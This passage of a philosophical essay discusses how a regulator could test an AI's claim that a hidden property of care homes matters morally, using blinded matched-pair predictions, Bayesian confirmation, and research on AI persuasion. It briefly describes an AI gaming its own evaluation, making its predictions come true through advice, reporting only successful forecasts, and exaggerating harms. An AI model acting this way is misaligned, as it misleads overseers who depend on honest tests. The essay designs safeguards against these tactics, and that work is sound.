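The depression forecast is the easiest to test properly. The regulator could proceed like this:

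1. Statisticians who have never seen a K label pair up homes that match on everything people can measure, including size, fees, staffing, the residents' ages and illnesses, and last year's rate of depression.
2. A fresh copy of the AI labels every home from records with the names removed. It doesn't know which homes form a pair or what anyone is going to count. The statisticians drop the pairs in which both homes get the same label. Say that 100 pairs remain, each with one K home and one not-K home.
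3. The regulator locks away the labels and the prediction, which is that in each pair the not-K home will have the higher rate of new depression. Nobody who lives or works in the homes sees the labels.
4. The AI and the regulator write down what else has to be true for the prediction to follow, and how they will check it.
5. A year later, nurses who don't know the labels interview the residents using a standard questionnaire. Someone then unlocks the file and counts the pairs in which the not-K home did worse, using a rule for ties that was in the file from the start.

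The AI has a fresh copy do the labelling because the original has already named depression as an outcome. An AI that knows it will be scored on depression could label a home "not-K" whenever it expects depression there, and K would then just be a forecast of depression. The copy might still guess what the regulator has in mind, so the prediction about coats is worth testing too, because there is no particular reason to expect labels designed to forecast depression to predict the coats correctly.

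The written assumptions matter because the prediction doesn't follow from K alone. It also assumes that the questionnaire works equally well in both kinds of home, that few residents move during the year, and that a home labelled not-K in January is still not-K in December. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a failed experiment shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false, not which one. If the prediction fails, the AI could therefore blame the questionnaire. If the file includes a plan for a second nurse to repeat every tenth interview, the AI can blame the questionnaire only when the two nurses' results disagree.

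Suppose the not-K home does worse in 70 of the 100 pairs. If the labels had nothing to do with depression, each pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of 70 or more heads in 100 tosses is

P(X ≥ 70) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.5¹⁰⁰, summed from k = 70 to k = 100, ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. Another way to read the result is to compare how well two hypotheses predict it. If the label picks the worse home 70 per cent of the time, any particular sequence of 70 hits and 30 misses has probability 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰. If the label is guessing, the same sequence has probability 0.5¹⁰⁰. Dividing one by the other gives about 3,700, so the result favours a hit rate of 70 per cent over one of 50 per cent by about 3,700 to 1. This is the most flattering comparison available, because 70 per cent is the rate that fits the result best. A hit rate of 60 per cent beats guessing by only about 430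 to 1, which is still a lot.

Both calculations treat the pairs as independent. If a few large companies own most of the homes, one company's bad year could determine the results of twenty pairs at once, and the evidence would be weaker than it looks. Matching also can't rule out that people prone to depression end up in not-K homes for an unmeasured reason. To test whether the homes cause the difference, the regulator could ask the AI how to turn a not-K home into a K home, make those changes in a randomly chosen half of the not-K homes, and see whether depression falls there. The figure of 3,700 to 1 is not the odds that M is true, because the two hypotheses concern only how often the label correctly predicts which home has more depression.

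### A stronger opponent than a coin

Comparing the label with a coin flip is a fair test only if the matching has removed every ordinary clue, and it won't have. The AI has hours of sound from each home and may notice that the night staff in one of them sound exhausted, which an inspector could also have noticed and described. So the label has to predict better than the baseline forecast, which is made without K.

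Suppose a good forecaster without the labels correctly picks the worse home in 64 pairs, and K does so in 70. They will agree about most pairs, and only the pairs they disagree about can show which is better. Say there are 26 of these, and K gets 16 right and the forecaster 10. If K were no better than the forecaster, it would still get at least 16 right by luck about 16 times in 100. So K's 70 correct picks, which would be very unlikely from coin flips, are only weak evidence that it beats a good forecaster. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the chance of doing as well by luck would fall to about 12 in 1,000, but that would take 800 homes.

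Ordinary AI forecasters have become good enough to make this a worry. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, gives AI systems and ten professional forecasters the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It hides the professionals' answers so that the AIs can't copy them. The professionals' team beat the team of leading AIs by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the summer. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large by chance about 93 times in 100, though four of the professionals still beat every individual AI.

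The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, where several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, however. Forecasting of this kind doesn't require moral insight. Metaculus instructs its own bots to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how events might lead to either answer, and an AI could forecast depression in care homes the same way.

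A forecaster can also score well without adding anything. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the probability the market gave when the question was set. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that copying this probability would score 70.93, on a scale where always answering "50 per cent" scores 50. The benchmark's own comparison models scored 51.5 without the market's probability and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the probability they were shown. In the care homes, last year's depression rate corresponds to the market's probability. A forecaster who just repeats last year's ranking may look skilful, so the statisticians match the homes on last year's rate.

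The regulator would do best to compare K with two baselines, a second AI given the same recordings and a statistical model built only from features that people can name. The second AI is a strong baseline, but it might have found K for itself. If it also gets 70 pairs right, either K adds nothing to ordinary forecasting or both systems are using K. If it gets the same 30 pairs wrong as the K label, it is probably relying on something very like K. The statistical model avoids this problem but is easier to beat. If K beats the model but not the second AI, K carries information that human categories don't capture, though any good AI forecaster may pick up the same information.

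### Why wait a year?

The regulator already has years of depression figures and could check K against them now. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether fitting old facts counts as much as a successful prediction.

Karl Popper judged theories by what they rule out. He admired Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight by a certain amount, because observations during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it. He was unimpressed by psychoanalysts, who could explain a man drowning a child as easily as a man dying to save one. The AI's pages of explanation are even harder to test than the psychoanalysts' theories, because nobody can follow them well enough to say what they rule out. The test therefore has to rely on the predictions locked in the file, which do rule out some outcomes.

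Popper's standard is hard to apply after a failed prediction, because the AI can always blame an assumption. In 1970, Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists do this all the time, often rightly. He proposed judging the adjustments as a series, which is *progressive* if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away the failures. If the AI blames a bad year on influenza, it should also predict that K did well in the homes that escaped it. The series is degenerating if the AI redraws the line between K and not-K every December to fit that year's figures but forecasts the next year no better.

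John Worrall holds that how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, not on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's theory gives the right drift without being adjusted to fit it, so on Worrall's view the drift supports the theory as much as a new discovery would. Worrall's view also explains why Farr's formula earned little credit for fitting the cholera deaths Farr had derived it from.

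By this standard, old depression figures would be a good test of K if the AI had not used them. But nobody can go through K's derivation to see what went into it, as physicists can with Einstein's. Deleting the figures from the records wouldn't be enough, because traces of them would remain in the prescriptions, rotas and menus. Next year's figures are the only ones the regulator can be sure the AI didn't use. Worrall may be right that time is irrelevant in principle, but with a system this opaque, waiting for new figures is the practical way to meet his condition.

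The regulator also has to count the predictions that fail. If the AI makes forty worthless predictions and each has a 1 in 20 chance of coming true by luck, about two will, and an AI that reported only those two would look well informed. In Dominus's analysis, two of the 527 forecasters did significantly better than the market's number when tested one at a time. But luck alone would have produced about two such results among the 90 forecasters whose true advantage might have been zero. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that no forecaster had demonstrably beaten the market.

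### What the label measures

A high hit rate would show that the label predicts depression. Calling the label a detector of wrongs adds an interpretation. Psychologists have had to think hard about such interpretations because they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough evidence if the psychologist claims only that the test predicts sweating. But if the psychologist claims that it measures *anxiety*, people can reasonably ask for more evidence, which has to come from a network of laws that connect anxiety to other things. For example, if anxious people also sleep badly and avoid certain situations, the test scores should correlate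 with those things too. Cronbach and Meehl held that a term like "anxiety" has a place in science only if at least some of these laws mention something observable.

Researchers could build such a network around the claim that something about not-K homes makes people depressed. If the claim is true, the difference should grow the longer residents stay and shrink after they move to a K home. Residents of not-K homes may also sleep worse or see less of each other. Four years after Cronbach and Meehl, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that a good measure should also be unrelated to things it is not supposed to measure. If the K label followed neighbourhood wealth, the regulator should suspect that the label was measuring wealth.

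These findings would help show what K is, but they wouldn't help test the claim that not-K homes do wrong to people who are no worse off, because no known law connects that kind of wrong to sleep, length of stay or anything else in the records. Adding more outcomes would enlarge the network around D but wouldn't connect that version of M to it.

### Predictions that an AI can make come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money, which he called a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. The depression forecast could fulfil itself in the same way if the labels leaked. Good nurses would leave the not-K homes, families would worry aloud, and doctors would look harder for depression there and find more of it. An AI that helps to run the homes could also cause the predicted difference without a leak, for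 instance through its advice about rotas or medication, so the homes in the test should not take advice from the AI whose prediction they are testing.

These problems can be fixed because the nurses can count cases of depression without involving the AI. But testing the prediction "study my explanations for a month and you will agree that not-K homes wrong their residents" means exposing people to the AI, and AIs are now very good at changing people's minds.

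*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive AI can be, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

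The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it had beaten them. The total number of claims a group made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones did. People's sense that the other side had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much it had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05). An inspector reading about K would be in a worse position, because those people could at least have looked the claims up afterwards.

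If the AI correctly predicts that half of the doubtful inspectors will change their minds, it may only have predicted how persuasive it is. The prediction would be evidence for M if AIs were much better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this by having AIs argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AIs substantially raised belief when they argued for the theories and lowered it when they argued against them, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards.

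Arguing against the conspiracy produced more very large changes of mind than arguing for it, and correcting people afterwards undid the harm. Telling an AI to say only accurate things made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction works when the system can tell which claims are accurate, but it would do little to restrain an AI that was sincerely mistaken about K.

The regulator could run a version of this experiment by having the AI argue to one group of inspectors that not-K homes wrong their residents, and argue just as hard to another group that K homes do. If equal numbers in each group came to agree, the AI's forecast of agreement would not support its claim. If the original claim persuaded far more people, that would be some evidence in its favor, although the AI might simply argue better for what it believes. The regulator would have to tell the second group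 afterwards that the AI had argued against its own view.

A forecast of agreement is probably fairer if people are questioned months after they last talked to the AI, because its persuasive effect can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of their participants again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation in January would therefore do little to fulfil a forecast about what inspectors will think in December, provided that the inspectors stay away from the AI in between.

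Covert persuasion also seems to be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one chatbot subtly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and moved them by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments with overt persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. But an inspector who has agreed to study the AI's case for a month has volunteered to sit through its arguments.

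A fairer forecast would be about people the AI has no chance to persuade. Suppose the AI predicts, in a sealed file, that inspectors who have never heard of K will come to feel that something is wrong after living in a not-K home for a month, while inspectors in the matched K homes will not. If this happened, the inspectors would have formed their opinion from living in the homes, not from the AI's arguments. Success would still be weaker evidence for M than it seems, because a good forecaster can predict people's opinions whether or not those opinions are true, just as a pollster can predict a vote without showing that the public is right.

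### A chess lesson

People can sometimes learn concepts from an AI, and chess provides a good way to test whether what they learned is useful. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal workings for patterns that explained why it preferred one sequence of moves to another. They kept a pattern only if a second AI could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped any patterns that the games of strong human players explained just as well.

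Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles built around the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. In one position, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero put the bishop two squares further on, where the opponent would be tempted to push a pawn and weaken the king's defences. Several moves later, that weakness would make it worth giving up the queen. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain why the odd-looking move was better.

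The study was small, with only 12 or 16 puzzles per grandmaster at each stage. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. More importantly, a "correct" answer meant the move that AlphaZero would have played, so the scores measure how far the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero. The forecast that inspectors will come to agree about K also tests for agreement.

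Agreement is worth more in chess because everyone knows what winning is before the game starts. AlphaZero had shown its strength by beating opponents, and anyone who doubts the bishop move can play on from that position and see who wins. If the AI claims to have found a better idea of what a care home owes its residents, the regulator's inspectors have no agreed standard for testing it against the old idea.

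The regulator could still teach K by examples. If a second AI could learn K from a few hundred labelled homes and then sort new ones correctly, K would probably not be a quirk of the first AI, though it might still be a quirk of the records. The regulator could also try again with people, using selected examples instead of pages of explanation. If inspectors learned to match the first AI's labels in 80 out of 100 new homes, they would have shown that they could draw the distinction, whether or not it mattered. If they could also describe what they were seeing, they could judge for themselves whether it was wrong, as people do with the secretly read letters.

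## How far confirmed predictions raise the moral claim

When one of the AI's predictions comes true, the regulator should become more confident that K marks a real difference (D) and that this difference matters morally (M). Until derivative importance is discussed below, M means that K matters in itself, whatever its effects. But however many predictions about depression or coat pegs come true, M never becomes more probable than the regulator already thought it would be if D were true.

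### One prediction

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability that a claim should have once new evidence is in:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

Here E is the success of a prediction, P(D) is the probability of D before the test, and P(E | D) is the probability of success if D is true. P(E) is the overall probability of success, whether D is true or false.

Suppose the regulator initially gives D a probability of 0.2, since software often sorts cases by quirks of its training. It thinks the prediction has a 0.9 chance of success if D is true and a 0.2 chance if D is false. It also gives K a 0.3 chance of mattering if K is real, so M starts at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. These figures are invented, but the argument works the same way with others.

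If 1,000 AIs each made a claim of this sort, the regulator would expect the difference to be real in 200 cases and to matter in 60 of those. The prediction would succeed in 180 of the 200 real cases and 160 of the 800 spurious ones, or 340 in all. Of those 340 differences, 180 (53 per cent) would be real. If predictions succeed equally often for real differences whether or not they matter, 54 (16 per cent) would also matter.

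So one success raises D from 0.2 to 0.53 and M from 0.06 to 0.16. One failure lowers D to about 0.03 and M to about 0.01, because only 20 of the 660 failures involve a real difference and only 6 involve one that matters. The regulator learns more about M from a failure, after which it could nearly dismiss the moral claim, provided the AI can't fairly blame the questionnaire. A success still leaves M much more likely to be false than true.

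### Seventy correct picks

The 70 correct picks from the 100 matched pairs are much stronger evidence, favouring K over guesswork by about 3,700 to 1. Bayes' rule lets the regulator multiply its earlier odds by this ratio. D began at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, so the new odds are 3,700 to 4, a probability of about 0.999. But M rises only to 0.999 × 0.3, or about 0.30.

The same happens if the AI makes a series of separate predictions, each with a 0.9 chance of success if D is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false:

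| Successful predictions, with no failures | Probability of D | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.287 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.299 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.300 |

The first two successes do most of the work for M, and after the fifth there is almost nothing left to gain.

The figure of 0.999 for D is also generous, because it comes from comparing the label with a coin toss. A sceptic might count K as a real discovery only if it beats the baseline forecast, and K's lead of 16 to 10 over that forecast supports this by 2 to 1 at most. If the sceptic also started at a probability of 0.2, D in this stricter sense would reach only 0.33, and M 0.10.

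Evidence usually brings people who disagree closer together, as it does here for D. If one inspector starts by giving D a probability of 0.01 and another 0.5, the 70 correct picks raise those probabilities to 0.97 and above 0.999. But suppose the first inspector thinks a real difference of this kind would have a 0.05 chance of mattering, and the second thinks 0.9. They will then end the year giving M probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.90, which leaves them further apart on M than when they started.

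Philosophers disagree about whether either inspector has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), *permissive* Bayesians hold that the only clear constraint on someone's degrees of belief is that they obey the laws of probability. On that view, both inspectors are reasonable. Others think rationality demands more, perhaps even a single right figure in each situation. If there is a single right figure, at least one inspector is wrong, but counting depressed residents won't show which.

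### Where the ceiling comes from

The calculations so far assume that once the regulator knows K is real, the success of the prediction has no further bearing on whether K matters. In symbols, P(M | D and E) = P(M | D). When this holds, D *screens off* M from the evidence. The ceiling then takes two lines to derive:

P(D and M | E) = P(D | E) × P(M | D and E)

P(D and M | E) = P(D | E) × P(M | D)

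The first line is true of any two claims, and the second uses screening off. Since P(D | E) can't exceed 1, the result can't exceed P(M | D), which is 0.3 here. K can't matter unless it is real, so "D and M" is true exactly when M is, and the same limit applies to M alone.

A pack of cards works the same way. Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, consider a witness, Smith, who says that a drawn card is red. This makes it more probable that the card is a heart. If fifty more honest witnesses, all too far away to see anything but the colour, say the same, they can together make it practically certain that the card is red. But the probability of a heart rises only from a quarter to a half, and it stays there until someone sees the suit.

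A comparison of two AIs shows why D should screen off M in the care homes. Suppose a second AI draws the same line between homes and makes the same forecasts, but regards the line as morally trivial. It will also score 70 out of 100. The two AIs disagree about M but agree on everything a nurse could count, so the regulator can't use the score to choose between them.

The forecasts still support M, raising its probability from 0.06 to 0.30. Support does not always pass along a chain in this way, as another of Roche and Shogenji's examples shows. Learning that a card is a heart makes it more probable that it is a red jack, and learning that it is a red jack makes it more probable that it is a diamond, but a heart is certainly not a diamond. When each claim in a chain supports the next, screening off guarantees that the first also supports the last. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening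 off generalized*, credit Shogenji with pointing this out in 2003, and suspect that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach may have known it long before.

Roche and Shogenji prove that the support also gets weaker at each step, on all thirteen measures of support they list. However, their proof doesn't cover this case, because it excludes chains in which one claim logically implies the next or is implied by it, and M implies D. Treating M as a claim with two parts helps show how much support it gets. Philosophers of science have studied for decades how evidence supports such claims.

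### Tacking one claim onto another

M consists of D and the *moral half*, which is the claim that a difference of this kind would matter if it were real. The regulator gives the moral half a probability of 0.3, and the test does not change that probability.

If a theory of the tides predicts high water at noon, so does that theory combined with the claim that Napoleon disliked cheese. If a theory gains support whenever something it implies turns out to be true, high water at noon supports the combined theory too. This is the *problem of irrelevant conjunction*. The moral half of M is like the claim about Napoleon in that the AI's forecasts would be the same without it.

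In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, Hempel (1945) considered several conditions that a definition of confirmation might have to meet. He accepted the *entailment condition*, under which an observation confirms whatever logically follows from it, and the *special consequence condition*, under which evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from the hypothesis. He also required consistency, so that the same evidence could never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other.

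Hempel rejected the *converse consequence condition*, although it looks just as reasonable. It allows evidence for a hypothesis to confirm any stronger hypothesis that implies it. Suppose somebody observes that a certain bird is a raven. By the entailment condition, this confirms "the bird is a raven". By the converse condition, it also confirms the stronger statement "the bird is a raven, and Hooke's law holds". By the special consequence condition, it then confirms Hooke's law, which is about springs. The same steps would let any observation confirm any statement.

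An enthusiast for K could reason the same way without noticing. They would start with the depression count confirming that K is real, infer that it confirms that K is real and matters, and then infer that it confirms that differences of this kind matter. Each step seems harmless, but together they make a count of depressed residents look like evidence about right and wrong.

Hempel knew that evidence for a weaker claim often supports a stronger one, as Galileo's law of falling bodies supports Newton's law of gravitation. But Galileo's law is a special case of Newton's, in which one body is the Earth and the other is near its surface, whereas D is just what remains of M without its moral half.

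Most Bayesians reject a different step of the argument. They accept that the count confirms M, but deny that evidence for a claim must support everything that follows from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, news that one company's revenue grew makes it more probable that every company in its sector grew. Yet the news may make it less probable that a particular rival grew, since the company may have taken the rival's customers. Similarly, the count can make M as a whole more probable without making its moral half more probable.

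Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, work out how much the whole gains. They call X an irrelevant addition to a hypothesis H when P(E | H and X) = P(E | H), that is, when adding X makes no difference to how strongly H predicts the evidence. For D and the moral half, this is the same condition as screening off. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that evidence for H still confirms "H and X", but whether it confirms the whole less than it confirms H depends on the measure. For the single successful prediction, the figures are:

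| Way of measuring support | D | M |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: new probability minus old | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio: chance of success if the claim is true, divided by the chance if it is false | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Ratio: new probability divided by old | 2.6 | 2.6 |

On the difference measure, the gain for the moral claim M is always the gain for the factual claim D multiplied by P(M | D), here 0.3. On the ratio measure, the two gain equally, so the AI's owner could say, accurately but misleadingly, that the test had raised the moral claim by the same factor as the factual one. The regulator should therefore ask for the probabilities themselves.

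The owner could also say that the 70 correct picks "confirmed" M, but this is true only in the technical sense that they made M more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this confirmation as *relevance* and contrasts it with *firmness*, where a claim ends up more probable than not. M is five times as probable as before but still has a 0.70 chance of being false.

Some philosophers think irrelevant additions to a hypothesis pose no problem that needs solving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Theo Kuipers's suggestion that people can live with such additions, because only the original hypothesis gains any support of its own. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (2022) objects that showing the combined hypothesis gains less support than the original only softens the clash with intuition, and proposes giving up the intuition instead. The regulator need not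 take sides, because the probability of M is 0.30 whether or not it is natural to say that the count "confirms" M.

### Genuine confirmation

Other philosophers have tried to define confirmation so that it doesn't extend to tacked-on claims. *Confirmation Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a proposal by Nelson Goodman that evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every component. The count would then not confirm M, because it doesn't raise the probability of M's moral half.

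It is hard to say what counts as a component. If every logical consequence counts, no uncertain hypothesis will pass. For example, M implies "either M is true or the prediction fails", because an "either/or" statement is true whenever one side of it is. Before the single prediction is tested, this statement has a probability of 0.71, mostly because the prediction is likely to fail. After the prediction succeeds, the statement can be true only if M is, so its probability drops to 0.16. The same argument applies to D.

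The philosopher Gerhard Schurz avoids this by leaving out consequences with a part that any other statement could replace. "Either M is true or the prediction fails" would still follow from M if "the prediction fails" became "Napoleon disliked cheese", so it isn't a proper part of what M claims. Schurz calls confirmation *genuine* in the full sense when the evidence raises the probability of every proper part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence itself. Genuine confirmation is partial when the evidence fully supports at least one such part and lowers the probability of none. On this account, the count gives M only partial genuine confirmation, since it supports D but doesn't change the probability of the moral half.

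Schurz also shows that if no amount of the evidence raises the probability of one part of a hypothesis, the whole hypothesis can never become more probable than that part. In the table of repeated predictions, for example, M's probability rises with every new success but never exceeds 0.3. A hypothesis needs full genuine confirmation before growing evidence can make it nearly certain.

The same work deals with explanations made up after the event. Suppose someone says that there is a recession because God wanted one, and that whatever God wants happens. The recession raises the probability of this whole story, but it doesn't support the general idea that God decides such things, because that idea would have fitted a boom equally well. An AI that waited for the count and then declared that whichever homes had more depression were wronging their residents would be doing something similar. The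 regulator can prevent that by having the AI put its moral claim in the sealed file. But sealing the claim doesn't connect it to any of the forecasts, so their success still doesn't support it.

### The dilemma

The argument applies to any prediction about what K causes or what goes along with it. Step by step, it runs:

1. K matters only if it is real and a real difference of this kind would matter. So a successful prediction can raise the probability that K matters only by raising P(D) or by raising P(M | D).
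2. Raising P(D) alone can never take M above P(M | D).
3. The predicted effects either touch something that people already value, as depression does, or they don't, as with coats on pegs.
4. If they do, success supports the claim that K matters because of those effects, which is derivative importance.
5. If they don't, success leaves P(M | D) unchanged.
6. So no successful prediction about effects takes the claim that K matters in itself above the ceiling.

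Premises 1 and 2 are arithmetic, and premise 3 covers every case, though people may disagree about how to classify some effects. Premise 5 is hard to deny for coats. Someone could object that the choice of peg reveals a loss of dignity, but then the effect involves something people value, so premise 4 applies instead.

Premise 4 is too strong. Wrongs that people can recognise often make their victims depressed. For example, many residents whose carers treat them with contempt will be miserable. So if the regulator learns that K affects people's mood, it might reasonably think K is a little more likely to be a wrong, and not only a cause of harm.

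Suppose the regulator divides the 0.7 chance that a real K does not matter in itself equally between innocent differences that depress people, such as dark corridors, and innocent differences that have no effect on mood. Suppose also that a wrong would depress people as reliably as dark corridors do. A long run of successful forecasts then rules out the differences with no effect on mood. That leaves 0.3 for a wrong and 0.35 for something like dark corridors, so P(M | D) rises to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. More successful forecasts cannot raise it further, because dark corridors predict the depression just as well as contempt does.

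So effects can raise the ceiling somewhat but don't remove it. The extra support also comes from a generalisation about familiar wrongs, and nobody knows whether K resembles them. The AI has said that K wrongs people even where nobody is worse off, which makes K an unusual wrong and the generalisation a poor guide to it. The higher figure of 0.46 is therefore a best case for the AI.

There are three ways to do better, all of which raise P(M | D). The first is a bridge principle, if one exists, that links mattering in itself to something people can observe. The second is agreement between the AI's verdicts and people's on cases that people can judge for themselves. The third is the AI's reliability, since successful predictions might be a sign that its moral judgments deserve more weight. In that case D would no longer screen off M, because the regulator would learn about the AI as well as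 about K.

If one of these raised P(M | D) from 0.3 to 0.6, the 70 correct picks would support M at about 0.6 too. The forecasts would be useful here, because without them D would still be at 0.2 and M at only 0.12. Most real differences between care homes, such as whether their street numbers are odd or even, don't matter morally, so 0.3 is a high chance to give K. If the regulator chose it partly because the AI said K mattered, it has already used some of the AI's credibility and has to avoid counting it again.

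### Acting on a probability of 0.3

The regulator may have good reason to act even though M is probably false. People who use weather forecasts face this kind of decision all the time. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who can pay for protection against bad weather. If protection costs a tenth of what the weather would otherwise destroy, it is worth buying whenever the chance of bad weather is above 0.1. In general, a precaution is worthwhile when

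probability of harm × size of harm > cost of precaution

provided that the precaution would prevent all of the harm. With M at 0.30, the regulator should pay for anything that costs less than three-tenths of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a builder can make a new home K for an extra £3,000. That is worth doing if not-K would wrong the residents at least as badly as a loss of £10,000 would hurt them. Rebuilding an existing home for £2 million would require a wrong worth about £6.7 million, before counting the distress of the residents who had to move.

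A farmer knows from past frosts roughly what a frost costs. The regulator has no experience of the wrong in not-K homes, and the only estimate of its size comes from the AI. If that estimate is £10,000 per home, the regulator will just about break even on the new building. If it is £10 million, the formula supports rebuilding every not-K home in the country. The 100 pairs give no reason to prefer either figure. An exaggerated harm is also more dangerous than an exaggerated probability, because a probability can't go above 1 and the harm the AI can report has no limit.

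Multiplying 0.3 by the AI's figure would be a mistake in any case. The 0.3 is the chance that K matters at all, even very slightly. The chance that it matters as much as a loss of £10 million is smaller, perhaps far smaller, and the regulator needs to estimate it separately.

One cautious approach is to base the estimate of harm on a wrong that people understand. The regulator could ask what it would spend to stop staff from secretly reading residents' letters. If it would spend £5,000 per home, it could treat the wrong in not-K homes as no worse than reading the letters and spend up to 0.3 × £5,000 = £1,500 per home to prevent it. This would be too little if the AI has found something much worse. But people would set the figure, and the AI could not raise it by describing the wrong in stronger terms.

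Even with a limit of £1,500, the regulator is assuming that if K matters, the not-K homes are the ones at fault. It can't establish this from the depression count if the wrong leaves nobody worse off. The regulator might split its 0.3 into a 0.2 chance that not-K homes wrong their residents and a 0.1 chance that K homes do. If the two wrongs would be equally bad, switching a home to K has a 0.2 chance of preventing a wrong and a 0.1 chance of causing one. The net chance of doing good is then 0.1, and the most the regulator should spend falls to £500.

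## Whether observations can support a moral claim at all

A bridge principle could take M above the ceiling if it linked mattering in itself to something inspectors can observe. Some philosophers doubt that any such link exists, for K or for anything else, because they think facts about right and wrong make no difference to what people observe. If they are right, the regulator's difficulty has little to do with AI, and better forecasts won't remove it.

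### The cat and the vapour trail

In *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman (1977) asks whether people can test moral principles as they test scientific ones. They can test them against imagined cases. Suppose it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. This principle implies that a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others should save the five, and the doctor should. But it also implies that the doctor should cut up a healthy patient and share out his organs among five people who need them, which is surely wrong. This test only compares the principle with people's feelings about an imagined case, and Harman wants to know whether anyone can test a moral principle against the world.

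He compares two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Somebody else turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and thinks, "That's wrong." Neither has to work anything out. Both rely on what they already believe, since a person who knew no physics would see only a streak, and Harman doesn't count this against either of them. His argument turns on what explains their thoughts:

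1. An observation is evidence for a claim only if the truth of the claim helps to explain why the observer made it.
2. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail that the physicist saw.
3. The best explanation of the passer-by's thought includes the children, the burning cat and the passer-by's moral outlook. Adding that the act really was wrong explains nothing more.
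4. Other moral observations are like the passer-by's.
5. So moral observations are evidence about the people who make them, and not about right and wrong.

Harman accepts that a moral principle can explain why it is wrong to burn a cat, but he argues that it doesn't explain why anyone *thinks* it is wrong. He also considers children who burn the cat precisely because it is wrong. He argues that their belief explains what they do, even though the wrongness itself seems to cause the fire, because they would act on that belief whether or not it was true.

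Harman also doesn't require direct contact with what a claim is about. Nobody can see or touch the number 12, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support mathematics indirectly. According to Harman, nobody ever needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

The AI's announcement that not-K homes wrong their residents also needs explaining. The regulator can explain it by the AI's training on human moral writing and whatever difference the AI has detected in the recordings. That explanation may well include D, but it does not require M.

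### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

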